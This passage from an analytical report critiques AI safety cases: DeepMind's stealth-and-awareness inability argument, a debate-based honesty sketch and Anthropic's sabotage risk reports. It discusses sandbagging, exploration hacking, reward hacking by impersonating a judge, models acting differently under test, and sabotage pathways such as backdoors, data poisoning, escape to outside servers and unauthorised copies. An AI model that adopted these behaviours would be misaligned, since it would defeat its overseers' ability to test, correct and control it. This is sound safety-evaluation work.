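Two of the defeaters the reviewers list under logical validity are not about validity. One is that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because its instructions may contain the information it needs. The other is that a model with situational awareness but no stealth could also cause severe harm, for example if staff approved of what it was doing. In both cases the reviewers advise DeepMind to replace "or" with "and", so that it would have to show the model lacks both abilities.

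If either defeater is right, H can be true while S or A is false. The first premise is then false, and the argument is valid but unsound. The reviewers labeled both defeaters as attacks on the claim that harm needs both abilities, which supports this reading. Both are therefore rebutting defeaters, and rechecking the logic of the step would not answer them.

Changing only the second premise would not help, because the argument would still rely on the false first premise. The advice works if DeepMind changes both:

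1. H implies (S or A).
2. Not S, and not A.
3. Therefore, not H.

This is also valid. Its first premise is easier to defend, because harm now has to need only one of the two abilities, but its second is harder to establish. The two versions treat models differently:

| Abilities the model has | How it might still cause severe harm | Original version clears it | "And" version clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
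| Both | Scheming | No | No |
| Stealth only | Its instructions supply the missing information | Yes | No |
| Awareness only | Staff approve of what it is doing | Yes | No |
| Neither | It makes a mistake in an important system | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that "and" only partly repairs the argument. The reviewers describe a coding agent that changes the settings of an online service. The change passes the automated tests and a person approves it, but it causes a widespread outage under ordinary variations in demand. The reviewers list stealth and awareness as helpful but not necessary in this scenario. The copies of Model M that lose the error runs also need neither ability. To exclude such cases, DeepMind would have to limit H to scheming or add an argument about mistakes.

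The reviewers also justify the change by noting that guidance on safety cases discourages "or", since an argument often needs both subclaims to be convincing enough. This objection is weaker, because "or" is appropriate in a split by conditions for harm if harm requires each condition.

The "and" version would probably also fail sooner, because a model would only have to gain one of the two abilities. Developers want models to have more situational awareness, since it makes them more useful as agents.

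### From test scores to missing abilities

The top step of the argument has no gap, but a lower step does. DeepMind supports the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth with two subclaims: the tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require, and the model does worse on them than people do. Both could be true of a very stealthy model that deliberately did badly on the tests (sandbagging). The step therefore also needs a side-claim that the scores reflect the model's full ability.

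In the awareness branch, sandbagging would instead make a subclaim false. The subclaim is that any model that fails the tests lacks basic awareness, but an aware model could fail on purpose. Because such a model would violate a subclaim, it does not reveal a gap in the step from the subclaims to their conclusion.

DeepMind had raised sandbagging as a doubt, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out. They criticised the lack of a "proof" that it did not happen. Proof is probably too much to ask, but it is reasonable to ask for evidence for the side-claim. Google later provided some for a newer model in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes automated and manual checks of test transcripts that found no sandbagging. In one stealth test, the model wrote that it might "sandbag" by dropping its secret goal, then decided against it.

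The same checks cast doubt on what the awareness tests measure. Gemini 3 Pro solved only three of the eleven tests, but several transcripts showed that it knew it was a language model in an artificial environment. The tests record whether a model acts on what it knows, so they can't distinguish an unaware model from one that is aware but doesn't act on it. The reviewers had a similar concern about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

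The eleven situational awareness tests also overlap. DeepMind divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, using those facts to pursue a goal, and seeking new information. But nine of the tests all check whether the model realises that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They thought that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and that two others were weak evidence against it.

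Overall, they judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims about performance on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They gave no numerical estimates because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

### Testing the model without its surroundings

S and A also change meaning between the two premises. The first premise concerns what an AI needs in a particular deployment, where it may have tools, stored notes and access to company documents. DeepMind's tests mainly measured the model on its own, usually in a single session. The second premise therefore needs a side-claim that the deployed system has no more stealth or awareness than the tested model. DeepMind's wording also changes, from "basic" awareness in the first branch to "sufficient" awareness in the second,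 and the argument is valid only if both words refer to the same level.

The side-claim about the deployed system could easily be false. A model that learns little about its surroundings in one session may learn a lot over three months if it can read notes from earlier sessions, as M can. The deployed system would then have an ability that the model lacked in the tests, even though the test results were accurate.

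Google gave Gemini 3 Pro supporting software to help it reason and plan in these tests. This makes the tests somewhat more realistic, but the software isn't a substitute for the memory, permissions and monitoring of a real deployment. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either test the system it deploys or restrict the claim to what it tested.

### Limits of the review

The reviewers saw only published material. They criticise DeepMind for not providing a structured record of hazards or a target for reducing risk, but acknowledge that these may exist inside the company. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research.

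They set out to show that the system was unsafe, and some of them had not worked on safety cases before. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0. The argument was written in another style, so it unsurprisingly departed from that method's format in many places. The objections to the first premise don't depend on the format, so they deserve the most weight.

DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began. It also had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no response from it. The reviewers praise DeepMind for setting out its argument so explicitly, and they attribute the shortcomings to the state of the field, not to DeepMind alone.

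### Google's later use of the argument

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google narrowed the first premise to three threats that it expects to be important, which are sabotage of code, research and decisions. It claimed that models need both stealth and awareness to cause severe harm in these ways. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model lacked sufficient stealth and awareness. This conclusion is broader than the premise, which covers only the three threats, so it needs a side-claim that no important route to severe harm lies outside them.

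The argument is now also part of Google's rules for accepting risk. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, gave only illustrative capability levels for misalignment, with no explicit acceptance criteria. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised on April 17, makes the combination of stealth and situational awareness one of the levels Google tracks. Google accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of the tracked levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. A model with only one of the two abilities would not reach the new level, so this rule depends on the premise that harm needs both. The revision came out ten days before the date on the external review, so it was not a reply to that review.

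DeepMind's researchers did not expect to rely on inability forever, and *Evaluating and Monitoring for AI Scheming* describes a plan to monitor models' written reasoning once they are capable of scheming. Under the 2026 policy, Google will also consider tendencies when it assesses a model that has reached the new level. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% in more adversarial testing. The models usually acted more safely when they recognised a test, so these figures may understate how often they would misbehave in real use.

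### A robotics company reuses the argument

In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reported an attempt to reuse DeepMind's argument at Robot-Corp, the fictional company that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Its robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both this trial and the earlier review, so the trial is not an independent check.

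The team found that Robot-Corp could not adopt the argument unchanged. DeepMind's version had unresolved defeaters, and its threshold for harm was too high. Robot-Corp regards a loss of more than $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty as unacceptable, whereas the reviewers had assumed a financial threshold of $1 billion for DeepMind. A model that can't cause $1 billion in damage might still write code that makes a robot injure someone.

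The other obstacle was oversight. DeepMind's premise that harm needs top human-level stealth holds only if oversight is good enough to stop anything less stealthy. With that condition written out, it becomes:

(oversight is good enough AND H) implies S

A customer gets the model but not Google's oversight. The team therefore suggests that DeepMind's argument was arguably a control argument all along.

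Robot-Corp's first draft inherited the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. The team withdrew this assumption because no measurement could disprove it. They replaced it with a claim that Robot-Corp can test by planting harmful changes in the code and measuring what share the checks catch. The team also relabeled the statement "all scheming harm needs both abilities" from a premise to a defeater.

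The revised safety case adds physical limits on the robots and stricter checks on code, and the team expects to drop the inability branch. Robot-Corp would now first decide whether to pay for developing these controls, and would decide whether to use the agent only once it had evidence that they worked. The team thinks inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable models, and cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent showed both stealth and situational awareness.

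The new argument also has gaps. Its top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, and scheming's share of that limit is 1 in 40,000. The team splits scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's other systems, but the draft gives the robots' code alone a limit of 1 in 40,000. If each route had a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing harm, the robots' code would be within its limit, but the total for scheming would be 1 in 25,000, which exceeds its share. The team notes that it has not yet divided this share between the two routes.

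A side-claim that all residual risks have been identified also remains open. The team objects that long use of the agent may change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee. They rate this doubt as serious and believe that neither more evidence nor a better argument can remove it.

Robot-Corp can still rely less on that side-claim. If no code can override the limits on a robot's movements, those limits will help protect the people beside it from hazards that nobody listed, including careless checking by staff who have come to trust the agent. The limits would do little to prevent a financial loss of more than $10 million, so the company would still rely on its list of risks for that kind of harm.

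## Testing an argument that debate training makes a model honest

An inability argument stops working once a model gains the missing abilities. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a possible replacement. They assume a slightly superhuman research agent that could do egregious harm, and try to show that training has made it too honest to do so. They call this a sketch because much of the evidence depends on future research, and they say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

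The agent does AI research inside an offline data centre. Developers send in a question, let the agent work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, retrieve the paper it produces and reset the data centre. A second copy of the model, the oracle, helps researchers plan their work but can't run code. The top claim is that this system will not cause unacceptable outcomes, such as sabotaging the company's research with false results.

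Debate training is supposed to make the model honest. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. A judge who could never check 12 hours of the agent's work may still be able to settle a dispute about one step that a rival system has pointed out. Another AI system simulates the human judges.

The argument has four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
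2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate does not rise above ε, a slightly larger fraction.
4. At an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

A pair of debaters is in equilibrium if neither could win more by changing its strategy while the other's stayed the same. The equilibrium is approximate if either could gain only a little. It is local if small changes would not help but a very different strategy might.

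### Do the four claims entail the top claim?

Claims 1 and 2 imply a limit on the error rate at the end of training, claim 3 extends that limit to the period of use, and claim 4 is that an error rate that low rules out disaster. The chain is deductive only if "error rate" means the same thing throughout.

The theorem meant to support claim 2 concerns an average over a set of questions, while claim 4 concerns the number of errors in a single run of the data centre. An agent with a low average could make no errors in most runs and a great many in one. If claim 4 is about single runs, the first three claims don't establish the error rate it needs. If it is about averages, the step is valid, but claim 4 is much harder to believe.

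Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, so the agent can make 10 errors per run. If eight coordinated errors are enough to get a disastrous result into a paper, claim 4 is false, even if the other three claims are true.

Buhl and colleagues write Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. How much damage an error does depends on which error it is, and they have no good way to tell which ones the judges would miss. They therefore treat every error as if the agent had chosen it to do as much harm as possible. That is suitably cautious, but it means that ε has to be very small. If Z is 8 and the company will accept a 1 in 100 chance that a run contains eight or more errors, the largest acceptable ε depends on how the errors are spread:

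| How errors are spread over runs | Average errors per run | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 7 | 0.07% |
| Independently and at random | About 2.9 | About 0.03% |
| As unevenly as possible | 0.08 | 0.0008% |

In the bottom row, one run in 100 contains eight errors and the others contain none. A scheming agent would have reason to behave like this, so this row matters most if the company wants to guard against scheming. Buhl and colleagues propose to support this part of claim 4 by calculating the expected number of bad actions, but that number is an average, and it is the same for all three rows.

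The calculation also depends on what counts as an action, which they list as an open question. Faking a result might take dozens of actions if an action is a single command, but only one if it is a whole experiment. The developer has to use the same unit for ε and Z, or the comparison between them is meaningless.

Seven errors per run are tolerable only if runs can't build on each other, since two runs together would allow fourteen errors. Resetting the data centre is meant to keep runs separate, but the agent might interfere with the reset. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same model would make similar choices in each.

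### Continued training and the list of harms

Claim 3 depends on continued training. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and developers retrain the model at regular intervals under the same rules. Retraining can reduce later errors, but it can't undo past errors or correct those that the judge fails to recognise. Claim 3 therefore also depends on the quality of the judging that supports claim 2.

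Continued training may also weaken claim 4. Buhl and colleagues point out that it could make the agent more capable, and that a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to do serious harm. Z could fall from 8 to 4, for example, while ε stayed the same. The developer therefore has to estimate Z for the model as it will be when the deployment ends.

A paper must pass several debates with a specially trained checker before anyone uses it. But the debates all use the same checker and the same simulated judge, so a falsehood that goes undetected in one debate will probably go undetected in the others.

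Claim 4 also relies on a list of harms. Buhl and colleagues reason that the agent can affect the outside world only through legitimate output, illegitimate output or escape, which is exhaustive if the data centre is isolated. But the subclaims are about false papers, malicious code and escape, and "false papers" is narrower than "legitimate output". For example, an accurate paper could describe a training method that makes the company's next model more dangerous. A side-claim that the list of harms covers all relevant failures would have to rule this out, and the proposed support for it is threat modelling with expert advice. The sketch develops only the branch about false papers.

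### Correct answers that mislead

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so even a sincere mistake counts as dishonest. This is an odd use of the word, but it has an advantage over DeepMind's inability argument because the error rate includes accidents as well as scheming.

A more serious problem is that the definition does not count misleading omissions as errors. Suppose the agent writes a paper about a new monitoring system and truthfully reports that the system caught 90 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, but leaves out that the ten it missed were the only ones a capable model would be likely to attempt. Every sentence is correct, so the paper adds nothing to the error rate, but a company that relied on it could badly overestimate how well the system detects sabotage.

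The sketch's suggested question for the checker, "are there untrue claims in this paper?", would not expose the omission, though another suggested question, about whether the paper is informative, might expose it. Buhl and colleagues concede in a footnote that true but subtly misleading claims could pass the check. They expect that debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper would help somewhat.

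Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this freedom mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In the debates they analyse, one debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can object if a report is too inaccurate. Small distortions don't change who wins, but a debater can choose them so that together they convey information about a separate question the judge never asked. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent distortions over several rounds reduces the effect but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it. The result shows that a debater can steer what else the judge learns even when the verdict is correct. It is a proof of concept for a different form of debate from the one in the sketch, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be there.

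Even a perfect argument about the agent would not cover the oracle. Buhl and colleagues say the oracle needs a similar argument of its own, and they add a side-claim that combining the agent and the oracle creates no extra risk. They develop neither the oracle argument nor the side-claim.

The side-claim serves the same purpose as W2, the claim that copies of Model M do no damage together unless one commits sabotage by itself, and it could fail in the same way. If Z is 8 and the agent and the oracle can each make five errors, neither can cause a disaster alone, but together they can make ten errors, which is enough to cause one. For example, the agent could put a faulty script in a paper, and the oracle could assure a suspicious researcher that the script is fine.

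### Gaps in the evidence

Buhl and colleagues support claim 1 with three subclaims: there is an equilibrium that debaters with realistic computing power could play, training has settled into a local equilibrium, and this local equilibrium is an approximate global one. The second and third together entail claim 1 without the first, so the first belongs one level down, as a reason to believe the third.

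The third is the difficult one. Buhl and colleagues argue for it by elimination. They take the main danger to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They call this choice "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Exploration Hacking* that models built for the purpose can resist training in this way, and they list debate-based safety cases among the arguments that such resistance could undermine.

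Ruling out the main danger doesn't rule out the others. Suppose training has a 15% chance of failing through exploration hacking and a separate 5% chance of failing because it gets stuck on a mediocre strategy. Exploration hacking is then the main danger, but ruling it out leaves about a 6% chance of failure. The step is deductive only if exploration hacking is the only danger.

Developers can check for a local equilibrium more easily. A steady win rate alone is poor evidence of one, because both debaters may still be changing at the same pace. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes matches between each debater and slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. But these matches can't reveal a strategy that neither debater has tried.

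Claim 2 depends on a hypothetical exhaustive debate, too large to run in practice, that would follow every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated judge about each branch. The first subclaim is that the agent's answers match slightly altered outputs of this debate, and the second is that for most tasks all such outputs are true. "Most" could mean 51%, but claim 2 might need 99.9%.

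Buhl and colleagues explain in an appendix that in some steps they label deductive, the subclaims don't strictly imply the claim but "could be rephrased to do so". In their notation, a deductive step needs no side-claim, so readers may not notice that anything is missing. Rephrasing can also change how much evidence a subclaim needs. For example, replacing "most" with "99.9%" would remove one gap but make the subclaim far harder to support.

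The weakest supports in the sketch include these:

| Claim or side-claim | Support offered |
|---|---|
| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | A result about much simpler games |
| Exploration hacking is the main danger | None |
| The model did not hold back in training | A guarantee that nobody yet knows how to obtain |
| Small errors in judging subclaims do not change the overall answer | None |
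| Nothing else could make the exhaustive debate unreliable | Evidence that enough red-teaming has taken place |

The last row is meant to rule out problems with the exhaustive debate other than these three: its structure, its human judges and its sensitivity to small errors. Red-teaming is a reasonable way to look for a fourth, but the sketch doesn't specify how much red-teaming is enough.

### The same problem inside a debate

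To defend an answer, a debater splits it into subclaims, and the debate continues with one of them. Each split can therefore have the same faults as a step in a safety case. Suppose the question is whether a company may release a new model, and a debater offers two subclaims:

- The company may release any model that is safe.
- The new model is safe.

In the first subclaim, "safe" means that the model will not cause serious harm in use, and in the second, that it passed the company's standard tests. A judge who sees each subclaim separately, with its own definition, could correctly accept both even though the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which arises because judges see only the final subclaim of each branch. Some forms of debate use cross-examination to penalize inconsistencies, but the form Buhl and colleagues rely on does not.

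The honest debater can also lose when the split is valid. *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) reported experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

The standard example uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors efficiently. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and makes a subclaim for each range that it contains no factor. Together, the ten subclaims entail that the number is prime, but exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which.

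The honest debater must choose one subclaim to dispute, with a one-in-ten chance of picking the false one. The dishonest debater then divides the range covered by that subclaim into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the chance that the honest debater has picked the false subclaim every time is one in a million, so the dishonest debater nearly always wins, although both sides know that the argument contains an error.

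### Scoring subclaims with probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. Buhl and colleagues had this protocol in mind for their sketch. One debater, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities. The main steps are:

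1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover gains points if those new probabilities imply a different probability for the original claim, and it predicted the direction of the difference. It loses points if it predicted the wrong direction.
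5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats until human judgement settles the last one.

With the ten ranges, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while being certain that exactly one is false. This fits its initial estimate that the number has no chance of being prime. Each subclaim looks credible, but because exactly one is false, their 10% chances of being false add up to a 100% chance that the argument fails.

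The prover can't find the factor either, so it will probably choose a range without one. The estimator's 90% is then wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick, the next error will be about one point. The prover therefore gains little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. The scoring also gives later rounds more weight, so an estimator that lies early and gets caught late loses more than it gained.

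### What the theorem requires

The main theorem assumes that the prover can correctly answer the subclaims that arise. It also assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause only limited errors in the conclusion.

The number ρ measures stability. If the chance of error in each subclaim is at most 1%, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most ρ times 1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all 99 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 99.

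The estimator may also need much more computing power than the prover. The theorem's limit on the estimator's size includes the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for splits with few subclaims.

Given these assumptions, the theorem covers equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. In a debate with d levels, if the prover's ability and the stability condition each fail on at most a fraction δ/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, the prover is correct on a fraction greater than 1 − 5δ of them.

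To guarantee an error rate of 0.1%, δ has to be 0.02%. With five levels and ρ equal to 4, each condition can fail on only a fraction δ/4⁶ (0.02% divided by 4,096) of questions, or about one in 20 million. The equilibrium also has to be exact enough that neither side can gain more than about 1/20,000,000 of a point by changing strategy, where the last round is worth up to one point.

The word "approximate", which describes the equilibrium in both claims 1 and 2, could also change meaning within the safety case. A developer might call an equilibrium approximate because further training brings little improvement, which is the kind of evidence Buhl and colleagues suggest. That wouldn't establish the precision the theorem requires. Debate may work well under looser conditions, but a developer couldn't cite this theorem to show it.

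If the prover can't find a stable split, it tends to score badly even when its answer is right, so a lack of stability usually makes the system unhelpful rather than falsely trusted. But the guarantee is still an average over questions, which brings back the problem with claim 4. A developer who cites the proof should check which version they are using, because the July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem.

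### Theory since the sketch

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler rule. The second debater either shows that a split is too sensitive to errors, so the first debater loses, or picks a subclaim at random using calculated weights.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so checking one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad paper. If the debater had said that only 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper would be enough to overturn it, and a random check might have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it.

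Over five levels with ρ equal to 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false answer. About 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of exposing it. Checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion judgements if each split has 99 subclaims.

This guarantee applies to each question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Both improve on prover-estimator debate. A trained model's error rate can still vary across questions, since training may fail to produce the best strategy on some of them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

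Their result is in tension with the deductive standard for safety cases. Most deductive splits need every subclaim to be true, and a single false one can be hard to find among many true ones. Splits that provide more evidence than the top claim needs are much easier to check by debate. A developer could use proofs for splits that need every subclaim and debate for those with extra evidence, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims.

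For the theorem, Li and colleagues also assume that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct answer to the claim above, and that people can easily verify this for every split the protocol accepts. A reviewer of a safety case most needs to know whether this assumption holds. If it does, a false conclusion always has a false subclaim beneath it, and the protocol has a known chance of finding that subclaim. But if the split left something out, the conclusion can be false even when every subclaim is true, and the protocol then has no false subclaim to find.

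Another objection is that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They construct cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the correct answers, but cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. This weakens any inference from the existence of an equilibrium to claim 1.

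They also show that a few wrong verdicts can have disproportionate effects. In some cases, cooperating debaters can make as few as d mistakes if the judge is always right, but with k wrong verdicts the minimum becomes proportional to d times k. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to cancel out during training. The proof doesn't refute this, because it allows wrong verdicts to be as harmful as possible, but it does give more reason to worry about systematic judging errors.

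### Experiments with judges

Human judges seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

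AI judges gave mixed results, which matters because the safety case relies on simulated human judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. None of these models went through debate training as part of the experiment, so the figures show how useful a debate is to a judge and don't estimate ε.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic's arguments helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only a narrow prerequisite of the safety case, which is whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate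 signal.

Training experiments test claim 2 more directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained without an opponent earned rising rewards from an AI judge while its accuracy fell. It did this partly by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. With debate training, accuracy took longer to reach its peak but did not fall afterward. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

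These results make it more plausible that debate can reward correct answers, but they come from tasks whose answers researchers could check. The research agent would mostly face questions without an answer key. Before relying on debate for those questions, a developer could measure whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's objections, as Elasky and colleagues propose. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them.

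## Testing sabotage risk reports that list the ways harm could come

The debate argument depends on research that nobody has finished, but Anthropic has to judge models that it already uses. It publishes these judgements in sabotage risk reports, whose top claims are similar to the one about Model M. The first report, a pilot about Claude Opus 4, was released in October 2025. Bowman and colleagues describe it as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. The work took six months and involved hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

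In these reports, sabotage means autonomous, misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) claims that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 is very low but not completely negligible. It gives no number, because its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one. Reviewers therefore can't check whether several low risks add up to a very low one, whereas they could compare a total with the 1 in 100 in C.

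### Three general claims and nine pathways

Anthropic supports the top claim with three general claims about the model:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

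The pilot then covers nine pathways. For each, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe and how difficult the hardest action would be. It also rates how much reassurance comes from monitoring and from the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals.

| Pathway | Frequency | Difficulty | Reassurance from goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
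| Deliberately poor work across safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors that help future models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaks that damage Anthropic | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Escape to an outside server | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
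| A lasting unauthorised copy inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Swaying decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

If a pathway needs difficult actions, the first two general claims suggest that Opus 4 would fail or give itself away. If a pathway needs frequent misbehavior, the model would need a lasting goal, which is unlikely according to the third claim. Anthropic also expects that a few clear attempts would lead staff to restrict the model or remove it from important work. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to catch every attempt, since a long or difficult plan gives staff many chances to notice.

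Leaks require neither skill nor persistence, so the general claims help least in ruling them out. Anthropic says this is the pathway it is least able to rule out, but also the one furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

The arguments about all nine pathways rely partly on the model's lack of dangerous goals, so they are not nine independent reasons for confidence. If the third general claim is false, all nine arguments become weaker.

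### Does the list have to be complete?

Low risk on each of the nine pathways implies low overall risk only with a side-claim about unlisted pathways. Anthropic's side-claim is that the nine are "sufficiently representative", so that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance about overall risk. It argues that nearly all the risk would pass through one of the nine, or through a similar pathway that the same mitigating factors address.

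At the end of the list, Anthropic concedes that nobody understands the space of such risks deeply. It then claims that the evidence in the report largely mitigates any sabotage pathway that poses severe risks, instead of arguing that the list is sufficient. Anthropic calls this claim narrower, but it isn't, because it covers every severe pathway, listed or not. It would establish the top claim even if the list were empty, so the nine pathways serve only as examples of how the general claims apply.

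Reviewers can test this broader claim without guessing everything the list omits. The general claims protect least against an action that is rare, easy and needs no lasting goal. Leaks fit that description, but Anthropic expects them to add little to the risk of catastrophe, so reviewers should look for an action that also does great harm. For example, one copy of M could tell its company's release meeting that a failed safety test had passed. That single false sentence might lead the company to release a dangerous model.

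Anthropic has a partial answer, because its researchers try not to rely too heavily on any one experimental result. But this describes how Anthropic works rather than Opus 4, so another company could not cite it, just as Robot-Corp could not cite Google's oversight.

### Pathways that lead to other pathways

The pilot has no general side-claim about combinations of pathways, but Anthropic considers some of them. Backdoors could help later models with other kinds of sabotage, and an unauthorised copy of a model could go on to follow other pathways on the list. One way of poisoning training data would first require a different act of sabotage, and Anthropic says it has already dealt with such acts under the earlier pathways.

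This reply works if Anthropic has shown that the first act is unlikely, because the whole chain can't be more likely than its first event. But much of what Anthropic says about leaks is that they do little harm by themselves. If that is all it has shown, the reply fails, because a leak could still give somebody the information they need to do something much worse.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

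Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a clearer structure. It rests on four general claims:

1. Anthropic's current training practices are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
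4. The model has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to carry out long plans, so ambitious harm would be very difficult under the company's safeguards.

Claims 2 and 3 have the same form as A and W1 in the argument about M: what was tested for did not appear, and it would have appeared if it were there. Anthropic says that none of the first three claims is sufficient alone, but that together they make coherent misaligned goals very unlikely.

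Claim 3 covers only goals the model would have to hide. If Opus 4.6 has a dangerous goal only in situations nobody tested, it has nothing to hide during the assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that its case against such context-dependent misalignment is weaker, and relies on safeguards, supported by claim 4, to manage the remaining risk.

The report's definition of sabotage also includes altering research results "inadvertently", and its threat model includes innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. But the first three claims are about goals and the fourth is about ambitious harm, so all four could be true of a model that makes a disastrous mistake. The argument about safeguards would therefore have to cover mistakes as well.

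### How the lists changed

The Opus 4.6 report lists eight pathways. Anthropic dropped leaks and kept the other eight in the same order. Its broader Risk Report of February 2026 also lists eight, and the August 2026 edition repeats them with slightly different names.

The pilot suggests a reason for dropping leaks. A leak would reduce Anthropic's commercial advantage, which counts as a step toward catastrophe only if Anthropic's success makes AI safer overall. Anthropic assumes it does, but still expected leaks to contribute much less to catastrophe than the more direct pathways. These are reasonable grounds for leaving leaks out. But Anthropic also rated leaks in the pilot as the pathway most likely to lead to a significant incident, so removing them makes the listed risks look better controlled without any change to the model. When a report drops a pathway, reviewers should ask whether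 the danger has fallen.

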